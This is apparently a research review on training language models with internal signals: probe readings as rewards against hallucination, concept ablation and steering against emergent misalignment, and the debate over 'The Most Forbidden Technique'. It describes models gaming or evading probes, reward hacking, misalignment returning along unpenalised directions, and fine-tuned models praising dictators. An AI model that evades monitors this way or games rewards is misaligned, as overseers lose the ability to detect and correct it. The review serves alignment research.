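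Sign-matching heads were by far the more common type. Their presence predicted the nesting rule about as well as that of violation-detecting heads, even though sign-matching heads interfered with the rule. The result also held when Li, Kaufmann and colleagues ablated heads one at a time or replaced their attention with an average. The researchers suggest that sign-matching heads are a side effect of learning to nest, or that they malfunction on new data.

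A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. "The dog that does bark can run" should become "Can the dog that does bark run?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb would start with "Does". The training sentences fit both this rule and the correct one, which moves the main clause's auxiliary. Heads that attended to the main clause's auxiliary predicted which models would apply the correct rule to new sentences, but ablating these heads barely changed the models' behaviour.

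### How much causal evidence a developer needs

An internal pattern can therefore predict generalisation even when ablation gives no sign that the network relies on it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compare this to genetics, where researchers use correlations between inherited traits without knowing that one causes the other. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* makes a similar comparison to medicine, where a biomarker can indicate a disease without causing it. It looks for such markers in the overall geometry of a network's activations and argues that detailed circuit analysis often predicts failures poorly.

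Causal tests on familiar data can also mislead, because a mechanism that does no harm there when ablated could be the one that matters after a shift. Ablating attention in the bracket models lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new strings, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li, Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that backup circuits compensate on familiar data and become unreliable elsewhere.

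There is also evidence for using causal features. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Huang, Tao and colleagues in which causal features measured on familiar data predicted errors on new data better than non-causal ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues found their own pattern by training hundreds of small models whose behaviour on new data they could check, which a developer with one large model cannot do. It is hard to say whether the link between a pattern and a rule would survive a new architecture or training method unless we know why the link exists. Even in their experiment, a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to attending to violations on the new strings.

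*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example that requires both prediction and causation. A translation model makes gender errors, and two explanations fit equally well in repeated tests. The model may use professions as a stand-in for gender, or it may represent gender directly. These explanations predict different behaviour on new data, and only testing those predictions can show which one justifies an intervention.

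A correlation is enough for choosing among existing checkpoints if the developer has confirmed it on similar runs and a similar shift. Using the measure as a loss term requires causal evidence as well, because training then changes the pattern being measured. Training the bracket models to have more sign-matching heads would probably raise the measure but make the models worse at the nesting rule, since removing those heads' attention patterns made the models better at it.

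## Probe readings as rewards: the hallucination experiment

Training a model on a reward changes its weights, unlike choosing a checkpoint. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In *Features as Rewards*, they trained a language model by reinforcement learning, with probe readings as the reward.

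Hallucinations are expensive to penalise directly because each claim has to be looked up. Prasad and colleagues estimate that grading the first 300 training steps with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have cost about $344,000 in web searches alone. Grading them with probes cost about $3,800. Probes can grade claims only if the activations of the model being trained already contain information about whether a claim is true.

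### Locating, classifying and correcting claims

Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, wrote long answers to about 21,000 factual prompts. Gemini then picked out the checkable claims and looked them up. Of roughly five million claims, it found support for 65% and marked 23% as unsupported; the rest were unclear. Gemma then reconsidered the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its attempts.

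Prasad and colleagues used these labels to fit four probes to Gemma's activations. The probes are small attention networks, more flexible than a single direction w, and they work in sequence.

1. The localisation probe marks the stretches of text that make a factual claim.
2. The classification probe estimates the probability that each claim is false and flags it if the estimate is at least 0.7.
3. For each flagged claim, the model receives a separate prompt. It chooses to maintain, retract or correct the claim, and writes a short passage that does so.
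4. A correction probe or a retraction probe estimates the probability p that the passage resolved the error.

The reward is based on p:

reward for a correction = clip(p)

reward for a retraction = 0.65 × clip(p − λ)

Clipping keeps the value between 0.1 and 0.95. A correction with p = 0.8 earns 0.8. If λ is 0.1, a retraction with p = 0.9 earns 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52. A copy of the original Gemma also reads each passage. Unreadable passages earn −0.2, vague ones earn 0, and corrections that make a claim less precise earn at most 0.65.

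Retractions earn a lower reward because admitting an error is easier than fixing it. λ starts at zero and rises whenever retractions exceed 40% of attempts. After 60 steps, the model properly retracted half of the errors the probes had caught but fixed fewer than 3%. By step 360, it retracted 36% and fixed 17%, probably because λ had made retraction less rewarding.

Each step used 32,768 scored passages, so the full run used almost 12 million. A penalty for moving away from a recent version of the model limited how much the model could change during each stretch of training.

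### Why the reward probes read a frozen copy

During training, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes the text that the model being trained writes. The probes read the frozen copy's activations, not those of the model being trained.

Because the probes read a frozen copy of the model, the same text always gets the same probe score, and the learning model can raise that score only by writing something else. If the probes read the learning model, two versions of it could write the same false correction and receive different rewards because they represented it differently. Training could then favour the change in representation while the correction stayed false. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, the company's web summary of the experiment, adds that with a frozen copy, no gradient can pass through the probes into the learning model's activations.

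The frozen copy prevents one way of gaming the probes, but the model could still find wording that makes a false correction score well on the copy's probes, and it had 12 million attempts against a fixed target. Detecting this requires grading the text by some other means. The grades Gemini gave improved during training, so misleading wording does not seem to have been the main effect.

### Where the 58% comes from

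The full system reduced hallucinations by 58% on 999 test prompts with best-of-32 sampling. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 passages, a majority vote decides whether to correct, retract or maintain the claim, and the system keeps the passage of that type with the highest probe score. It then inserts the passage into the answer, and the model continues writing from there.

The table follows the number of false claims per answer, averaged over three runs.

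| Setting | False claims per answer | Share of the original number removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, corrections inserted | 9.6 | a further 35% |
| The same, not counting resolved errors | 7.4 | a further 13% |

Only the first 10 points come from the model hallucinating less on its own. The 35 points come from the effect of inserted passages on the text that follows them. After correcting a date, the model is less likely to base further claims on the wrong one, and it may also become more careful in general.

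The last 13 points are a net figure. The system resolved about 3.1 errors per answer, but it also "corrected" or retracted about 0.9 claims that had been right. A retraction counts as resolving an error, although it doesn't give the reader the right answer. Of the errors the probes caught, the system fixed 22%, retracted 36% and mishandled the remaining 42%.

Prasad and colleagues also ran the original model with the same monitoring and insertion, but with one passage per flagged claim instead of 32. We can use their published counts to calculate the reduction for both models with a single passage, and so estimate how much the change in weights contributed.

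| | Corrections kept separate | Corrections inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6% | 31% |
| Trained model | 31% | 57% |

Training adds about 25 points with or without inserted corrections, and inserting the corrections adds about 25 points with or without training. A developer who installed the probes but never updated the weights would therefore get more than half of the full effect. When corrections are inserted, about 10 of the 25 points from training come from fewer errors, 9 from a stronger effect on later text, and 6 from better corrections.

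Prasad and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the examples used to fit the reward probes. This simpler method did worse than using the probes as rewards. False claims fell by 39% with inserted corrections, but did not fall without them. The researchers evaluated only one such run.

They also compared the probes with Gemma's own written judgement. The original model wrote 256 passages for each flagged claim. Selecting among them with the probes resolved 34% of the caught errors, compared with 22% when selecting by Gemma's written grades from 1 to 10. In an earlier version of the project, training on such grades made the model hallucinate more. The activations may therefore contain information that Gemma cannot express in writing. The comparison is uneven, though, because the reward probes were trained on more than 600,000 of Gemini's grades and Gemma's written judgement was not.

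### Checks on the trained model

Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it did not reduce its false claims by saying less. With corrections inserted, the number fell to 59.1, a much smaller drop than the drop in false claims. Scores on standard benchmarks were nearly unchanged, apart from a fall from 69.2 to 67.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When Gemini compared the two models' answers, it chose the trained model's 50.9% of the time.

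Inserted corrections occasionally went wrong. In one answer about the court case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the trained model correctly withdrew its claim that a logging operation had been raided. It later wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing the case and retracting what it wrote. About 3% of answers failed in this way.

Prasad and colleagues also tested whether the reward probes still worked on the trained model. They ran the best-of-32 selection twice, once with the probes applied to the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. The chosen passages resolved about 55% of the caught errors in both runs, so a developer doesn't have to keep the original model running alongside the trained one.

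Goodfire concludes from it that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations. But the reward never depended on the learning model's representations, so the experiment could not show which was easier to change. The model may also have changed too little to disturb any probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that other models trained only by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their starting models, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998. It excluded those models from its main study because a model that has barely changed cannot show whether a probe still works after the model changes. In the hallucination experiment, the trained model's next-token probabilities also stayed close to the original's, with an average KL divergence below 0.02 on factual claims.

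### How well the monitor works in use

On validation data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94 (the same measure as the AUROC used earlier). In use, with corrections inserted, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (precision 0.85), and it caught 56% of the false claims (recall 0.56). With the corrections kept separate, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

The 0.94 and 0.56 figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The AUC describes how well the probe ranks false claims above true ones across all thresholds, while precision and recall describe its performance at a single threshold, here 0.7. If many false claims scored between 0.5 and 0.7 and nearly all true claims scored below 0.5, the ranking would be excellent, but the monitor would still miss many errors. The validation test also gave the probe claims that Gemini had already marked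 out. In use, the localisation probe has to find the claims first, and any it overlooks count against recall.

A fairer comparison is with the original model in the same setting, with corrections kept separate. The monitor caught about 62% of the original model's false claims and 61% of the trained model's. Training therefore did little or no damage to the monitor, which had missed more than a third of the false claims even before training.

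Training made the model worse at maintaining true claims that the monitor flagged by mistake. The original model with a single passage maintained such claims about 30% to 45% of the time, while the trained model almost never did. The reward rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, so the model learned to change or withdraw whatever the monitor flagged. This does little harm while about nine flags in ten are right, but on a subject where the monitor often gave false alarms, the model would probably change or withdraw many true statements.

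The evidence covers 360 training steps, one model and one behaviour. All four subjects in the test set (biography, medicine, law and citations) also appear in the training set, so the result shows generalisation to new prompts but not to new subjects. Gemini supplied the labels for the probes and also graded the test. If it consistently accepts some kind of false correction, the probes will have learned to reward that kind, and the test will count it as a success. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 examples by hand with their own web searches but give no error rate. They also say the model might learn to evade the probes with longer training.

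### What a frozen probe leaves out

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses probe readings as rewards. The probe runs on a frozen model and estimates whether a response meets each item on a marking scheme. The labels for the probe cost about $2.43.

In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write practice problems for a second model, the solver. They counted a coding problem as useful if the solver got it right in one, two or three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new problem would be slow, so they fitted a probe to predict usefulness from the activations of a frozen copy of the problem-writing model.

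The probe was right only 65% of the time on balanced data, where guessing would give 50%. Yet training on its readings raised the share of useful problems from 10% to 20%, measured afterwards by running the solver. Training on the solver's real results raised the share only to 14% and needed more than twice as many solver attempts. The probe reward also improved behaviour on shifted data. Wolf and colleagues tried the method on software bugs, using code repositories that neither the probe nor the problem-writing model had seen in training, and the share of useful bugs rose from 9.8% to 19.6%, though in a single run.

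But after training, about 74% of the coding problems were about sorting and ordering, compared with 32% for the most common topic before training. The frozen copy could not prevent this because the probe scores one problem at a time, so a thousand similar problems can each earn a high reward. Similarly, a model can earn high rewards for its corrections without learning to maintain a true claim. Using the lower of two probes' scores reduced the concentration only to 69%, and the share of useful problems fell to 17%.

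### Training against toxicity probes

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on probes at all, partly because training on a probe may make it useless as a monitor. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested whether this happens in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They used a version of Gemma-3-1B with no safety training, and linear probes that detect toxic replies from its activations. They trained the model in two ways.

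In the first, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments, and the probe picked the least and most toxic of the five. Direct preference optimisation then trained the model to make the least toxic reply more likely relative to the most toxic one. The probe read the model's activations before training began, so, as with Goodfire's frozen copy, the model gained nothing by changing its activations.

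In the second, the model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with a penalty on the probe's reading:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × probability of toxicity according to the probe

Here the gradient passes through the probe into the model. The penalty is meant for developers who want a model to learn from toxic text without becoming toxic.

Wehner and Fritz then tested two more sets of probes. The held-out probes were fitted before training but not used in it, and the new probes were fitted to the trained model. The table uses a separate text classifier to identify toxic replies. The starting model's rate of toxic replies was 22% or 23%.

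| Training | Toxic replies | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences from a text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Toxic comments, no penalty | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Toxic comments, one-probe penalty | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Toxic comments, ten-probe penalty | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

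New probes still worked after both kinds of probe-based training. In the preference experiment, they worked better than after training with the text classifier, which used no probes. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning preferences from a probe encourages the model to keep the features that the probe reads. The low score of 0.770 after text classifier training also shows that a probe can lose accuracy even if nobody trains on it, so a comparison run is necessary.

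The penalty achieved much less, lowering toxicity from 38% to 35%, a difference of three replies out of the 100 tested. In a separate trial that averaged ten probes, the rate was 36% with λ = 1 and 38% with λ = 1,000. One likely reason is that the penalty applied to toxic text that the model was learning to predict. The model could not change the text, so it could lower the reading only by representing the same text differently. The AUC of the single training probe fell from 0.974 to 0.942, but a new probe reached 0.973, which suggests that the model had slightly changed how it represented toxicity without losing the information.

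Wehner and Fritz ran each method once and describe their results as noisy. They also say they cannot tell whether the preference-trained model has stopped processing toxic ideas or merely avoids writing them. In some of the studies they cite, probe readings improved but the models' behaviour did not.

### What a causal reward would require

A probe's accurate readings show that the information is present in the model, but only interventions can show that the model uses it. Prasad and colleagues make the same distinction, and their reward requires only that the information be present. The correction probe predicts Gemini's grades, and it could do so partly from signals that only correlate with accuracy, such as how familiar Gemma is with the subject.

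Correlation may be enough when the reward is read from a frozen copy of the model. The copy grades text using little compute, and its readings only need to predict whether the passages that the learning model writes are true. A developer needs causal evidence to claim that training has changed how the model decides what to assert, or to read the reward from the learning model itself.

A causal version would first have to identify a representation of "this claim is false" in the frozen model. Changing this representation should make the model retract claims it would otherwise maintain, while equally large changes in random directions should not. *Control Reinforcement Learning* offers one way to search for such representations. Sparse autoencoders show which features are active but not which of them affect the output, so the method trains a policy to choose an autoencoder feature to amplify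 at each token and records which choices change what the model writes.

The reward would then have to measure the effect of the representation instead of its presence. Suppose the frozen model reads a new correction and would retract it with a probability of 0.30, but removing the "false" representation lowers that probability to 0.05. The reward could be higher the smaller this drop of 0.25 is. Each passage would need at least two runs of the frozen model instead of one. Backup components could also keep the drop small, so a developer would have to check for them and repeat the test on the kind of text the trained model produces.

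Even then, the reward would favour text that the frozen model represents as true. The original Gemma made more than 17 false claims per answer, so a developer would still need an outside source of facts to find errors the model does not represent as errors.

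## Removing concepts during fine-tuning to change generalisation

The hallucination experiment used a reading of a model's internals as a score that training tried to raise. A developer can also use internals without a score, by removing a concept from the activations and then training the model on its ordinary task. Researchers designed such methods for distribution shifts where the training data fit both a wanted rule and an unwanted one, but the two rules give different answers on the test data.

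### Male professors and female nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built an extreme case from a collection of professional biographies. Their training set contains only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier meant to recognise profession can label every training example correctly using only gender. Their test set has equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

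SHIFT (spurious human-interpretable feature trimming) works on the features of sparse autoencoders. These tools split activations into learned directions, called features, and people can often recognise what a feature responds to.

1. The researchers train a linear classifier on a language model's activations, using the biased data.
2. They estimate how much the classifier's loss would change if they set a feature to zero, multiplying the change in its strength by an averaged gradient, as in EAP-IG. If a feature for words associated with women has a strength of 2 and an average gradient of −0.3, removing it should raise the loss by about 0.6. They average these effects over the training examples and keep the features with large ones.
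3. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and at the words it makes more likely, and decides whether it is relevant to the profession.
4. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero and retrain the linear classifier on the same biased data.

The causal ranking makes the third step manageable. It left 67 features to inspect in Pythia-70M, of which Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, and 46 in Gemma-2-2B, of which they judged 43 irrelevant. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

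| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features removed | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT, no retraining | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
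| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

The concept bottleneck, a rival method, gives the classifier only an activation's similarity to each concept vector in a list. Like SHIFT, it needs no balanced labels, and its results on Gemma came fairly close to SHIFT's. Removing individual neurons worked badly, even when Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose them, because the neurons that encoded gender also helped to identify the profession.

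With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any labels from balanced data. In Gemma, only three of the 46 features had seemed relevant to the profession. The retrained classifier still reached 95%, so the activations presumably held other information about professions that the first classifier did not need when gender was available.

Retraining the linear classifier on biased data did not bring the gender cue back, but this was easy to achieve because the language model underneath stayed frozen with the features set to zero, so it could not rebuild the cue elsewhere. Marks and colleagues also present SHIFT as usable when nobody knows the unwanted cue in advance. This experiment is weak evidence for that, since they had built the data around gender and would have recognised gender features at once.

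### Ablating a direction while the whole model trains

In 2025, Casademunt, Juang and colleagues extended the idea to training that changes the language model itself, using a method called concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Its best-known test is on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by fine-tuning models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 fixed in advance.

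In CAFT, a researcher first finds directions that represent the unwanted concept, either with a sparse autoencoder or with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. During fine-tuning, the method removes those directions from the activations. For one direction u of length 1,

h becomes h − (u · h) u

The same projection applies to the gradient in the backward pass, so the gradient that reaches earlier layers has no component along u. Training therefore cannot lower the loss just by making the model represent more of the concept along u. After training, the developer uses the model without the ablation.

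An invented example shows why removing a concept during fine-tuning can change what the model learns. Suppose the output is w₁a + w₂b, where a is the unwanted concept's activation and b is the intended concept's. On every training example, a is 2, b is 1 and the correct output is 10. Both weights start at zero. Each weight's gradient is proportional to its activation, so w₁ grows twice as fast as w₂, and training ends with w₁ = 4 and w₂ = 2. The unwanted concept then contributes 8 of the 10 units of output. On new data where a is −2 and b is still 1, the output is −6.

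If training ablates a, the gradient for w₁ is zero and w₂ grows to 10. With the ablation switched off, w₁ is still zero and the output on the new data is 10. This happens without any term for the unwanted concept in the loss, because the ablation leaves w₂ as the only weight that training can change.

According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), CAFT with directions from principal component analysis reduced emergent misalignment from fine-tuning on insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Casademunt and colleagues tested the models with the ablation off, so the lower rates come from the fine-tuned weights.

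### Steering towards the unwanted trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering in their 2025 paper on persona vectors. It adds the unwanted direction during training, where CAFT removes it. To get an "evil" vector e, a researcher collects a model's answers under a system prompt that asks for evil behaviour and under one that asks for helpful behaviour, and subtracts the average activations of the second set from those of the first. During fine-tuning,

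h becomes h + αe

where α sets the strength. The vector already supplies the trait that the bad data call for, so the weights have less reason to learn it. The developer leaves the vector out after training.

Steering away from a concept during training can strengthen it. If training subtracts αe, it can lower the loss by changing the weights to add the same amount back, and this surplus remains once the steering stops. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt, with one run per setting, in which steering a 7-billion-parameter model away from the bad persona during training raised broad misalignment from 24% to 51%. Projection does not reward this compensation, because it removes whatever the weights add along the direction.

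In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned the model on four sets of subtly harmful answers and measured how often it misbehaved on general questions and on new questions from the training domain. Each result comes from one run.

| Training data | General, ordinary | General, steering | In-domain, ordinary | In-domain, steering |
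|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced misalignment on general questions by 97% on average, but on three of the four datasets the model also learned much less of the narrow behaviour the data taught. That behaviour, such as giving bad legal advice, is unwanted anyway, but its reduction shows that steering did more than change how the model generalised.

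Steering did not hurt harmless supervised tasks, and accuracy on questions in Faroese rose from 41.6% to 48.8%. Steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66% to 91% on school mathematics with ordinary training, but stayed at 66% with weak steering and dropped to 38% with strong steering. This is probably because supervised training supplies the right answers, whereas in reinforcement learning the steered model has to write its own attempts.

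Kaczér and colleagues also found a method that works about as well without intervening on activations. They mixed in 5% ordinary training examples, chosen because deliberately misaligned models assigned them much lower probability than an aligned model did. This cut general misalignment by 94% and left in-domain learning intact, though the answers were less coherent than with steering.

### An easier solution than the way around

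SHIFT, CAFT and preventative steering all need the training data to have another solution that is easier to learn than a way around the intervention. In the arithmetic example, suppose that a third activation, c, also carries the unwanted concept, in a direction that the researcher did not ablate, and that c changes sign on the new data. If c is 0.5 on the training data, it supplies 2 of the 10 units, and the output on the new data is 6, which is imperfect but much better than the −6 produced without ablation. If c is 2, it supplies 8 units, and the new output is −6, the same as without ablation, even though the ablation removed its target completely.

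The alternative also has to fit the training data well. If it leaves some error that the unwanted concept would remove, every further training step pushes the model towards bringing the concept back. Once the loss reaches zero, the gradient disappears and nothing pushes the model to work around the concept's removal.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, provide the best evidence of this happening. Unlike CAFT, their method does add a penalty on internals to the loss. They compared a normal and a misaligned version of Llama-3.1-8B and looked for autoencoder features that could both induce misalignment in the first and repair it in the second. They chose 20 at layer 20. Fine-tuning on bad financial advice then carried the penalty

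λ × average of Σₖ max(0, zₖ − zₖ,base)²

where zₖ is the strength of feature k in the model and zₖ,base its strength in a frozen copy of the original on the same text. (For features that misalignment weakens, the sign is reversed.) The penalty is zero unless training moves a feature in the harmful direction.

After one epoch, a strong penalty had cut misalignment on held-out questions from 40% to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. The features also worked for other kinds of bad advice. With a weaker penalty, misalignment fell by 93% on average across six domains, while in-domain performance fell by only 4%. Penalising random features had little or no such effect.

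When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They considered three explanations:

- The features might have changed their meaning. The autoencoder still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.
- Layers after the penalised one might have learned to produce the behaviour by themselves. But misalignment also returned when those layers were frozen.
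- Earlier layers might have started to carry the same signal along other directions at layer 20. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's, token by token, removed the misalignment. A new search there found further features that could control it, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

The third explanation fits best. The alternative was easier to learn at first, since one epoch taught the model to give bad financial advice without making it broadly misaligned, but it did not stay preferable. It is unknown whether CAFT would fail in the same way over a longer run. Its projection removes a direction completely but leaves all the others available.

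### When the task needs the concept

If every good solution uses the unwanted concept, removing the concept should either damage the task or push training towards a solution that bypasses the removal. Nadaf's experiment comes close to this case. He extracted the directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, before any harmful fine-tuning. He paired identical answers with both descriptions, so the differences in activation came from the described speaker. Four unrelated domains shared most of these directions.

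Projecting the concept directions out of the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Applying the projection only when an already misaligned model wrote its answers was less effective, removing about a third of the misalignment.

But the narrow behaviour disappeared too. The share of in-domain answers that followed the harmful training data fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf suggests that being a reckless adviser in one field is part of the general persona, so a model without that persona cannot learn the task. He also notes that the in-domain score comes from the same alignment ratings as the misalignment score, so anything that makes all answers look more aligned will lower both. He did not test whether the model had lost the misaligned persona or any ability to represent a bad character.

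Models trained with BLOCK-EM kept most of their in-domain behaviour on a similar kind of task, so a model does not always need the whole persona to give bad advice. BLOCK-EM only discourages 20 features from growing beyond their original strength, whereas Nadaf removed whole directions at several layers. The two also used different models. BLOCK-EM's milder constraint may leave enough of the concept for the narrow task, and perhaps enough for training to strengthen later.

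*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) blocks autoencoder features while fine-tuning ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical text. Blocking features that reflect artefacts of the data improved predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. This is evidence that blocking just any features would not have helped, although the two sets may have carried different amounts of information.

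CAFT has also failed when all the training documents concerned the same narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it to try to stop narrow training from leaving a recognisable bias in a model's activations. Removing five directions at the middle layer reduced the bias modestly, but a substantial amount remained in every model. Perhaps that should be expected, because a model could learn little from such documents without also learning their subject.

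### Comparisons with other methods

Testing only for emergent misalignment can make these methods look better than they are, because anything that stops a model from learning or generalising will also prevent emergent misalignment. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, designed nine tests in which the model should learn and generalise one trait but not another. In one, the model was trained on dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French, and should learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

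On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off than preventative steering or inoculation prompting, which asks for the bad behaviour in the training prompt and drops the request afterwards. Riché and colleagues' own method, which attaches a small set of frozen weights that already produce the unwanted trait, did best. They acknowledge that the uncertainty is large. The comparison also slightly favours steering and inoculation prompting over CAFT, because in the four tests on emergent misalignment they reported the best result from up to three versions of each.

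Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, object that Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on only two models and that each new model needs its own autoencoder and its own interpretation of the features. The first objection is fair, but the second is partly wrong. The tenfold reduction came from principal component analysis, which needs no autoencoder, though someone still has to choose the directions. Their experiments also raise doubt about how often fine-tuning causes misalignment. After training on insecure code, only two of 12 open models became consistently misaligned across repeated runs, and both had more than 200 billion parameters.

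They recommend stopping training earlier. In the seven runs that produced misalignment, the last safe checkpoint had learned 93% of the narrow task on average, and at least 90% in five of them. This stopping criterion uses only behaviour, not interpretability. However, the developer must know which misbehaviour to test for, and the test can miss some of it. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B, one of the two large models, behaved much like the fully trained version.

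## The dispute over training on model internals

With BLOCK-EM, misalignment came back along activation directions that the penalty did not cover. Some AI safety researchers expect this to happen whenever developers train on model internals, and worry that a developer might not notice.

The objection became prominent again in February 2026 in response to *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, the company that ran the hallucination experiment. Goodfire wants to work out what each training example would teach a model and let the developer choose which parts the model learns. For example, a model could learn arithmetic from a text written in pirate-speak without learning to talk like a pirate. A day later, *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described this approach as an apparent case of "The Most Forbidden Technique".

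### The case against

That phrase comes from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote in March 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the techniques they use to find out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the risks of AI, had made the underlying point in 2022, writing that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". He argued that training a model not to trigger a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

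The argument rests on three premises:

- Training takes the cheapest available route to a better score.
- Changing how a network represents something can be cheaper than changing what it does.
- Developers will need the measure later, as an independent test of the model.

If all three hold, training against a deception probe could leave a model as deceptive as before but no longer detected by the probe. The developer would then be worse off than if the training had had no effect, because the probe would give false reassurance.

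Goodfire concedes in its essay that if a developer sends gradients through a probe to remove a behaviour, the model learns to evade the probe. The disagreement is about whether other ways of using internals also fail.

### Whether an honest solution pays as well

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agrees that gradient descent favors whatever is easiest to learn. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (February 2026), he argues that the outcome therefore depends on whether the model has an acceptable way to do well in training besides defeating the developer's intervention. If it does, as with concept ablation, the intervention only has to be harder to defeat than the acceptable way is to learn.

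*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) makes a similar case for using a probe as a reward. Suppose a model makes 32 attempts at a task, and an accurate probe flags 16 of them as reward hacking (earning a high reward in a way the developer did not intend). Very few of the other 16 will be hacks, so training mostly reinforces honest attempts.

This is true at the start of training, but it may not stay true if hacks that the probe misses get more reward than honest attempts. Suppose that each update raises the ratio of missed hacks to honest attempts by 1%. If the ratio starts at 1 to 100, the two become equally common after about 460 updates. If it starts at 1 to 10,000, this takes about 930 updates, so making missed hacks a hundred times rarer only doubles the time. But if honest attempts get as much reward as missed hacks, the ratio doesn't tend to grow. Over a long run,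 the probe's accuracy may therefore matter less than whether honest attempts get as much reward.

### Gradients through a probe and rewards from a probe

Changing the representation is most clearly easier than changing the behaviour when gradients pass through the probe. A linear probe measures one direction, while the circuits behind a complicated behaviour may extend over much of the network. As noted in the March post, gradient descent can rotate one direction much faster than it can rebuild those circuits.

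A reward works differently. Let R be the reward for a text y, equal to its task score minus a penalty for the probe's reading. If the probe reads the model in training, R depends on the model's weights as well as on the text. The gradient of the average reward is then

∇ E[R] = E[ R × ∇ log p(y) ] + E[ ∇R ]

where E is the average over texts the model writes and p(y) is the probability that it writes y. The term with ∇ log p(y) makes texts with high rewards more likely. The term with ∇R would change the activations so that the same text gets a better reading. Standard reinforcement learning for language models leaves out the ∇R term, whereas a probe penalty in the loss follows exactly this kind of gradient. If the probe reads a frozen copy, as in the hallucination experiment, ∇R is zero anyway.

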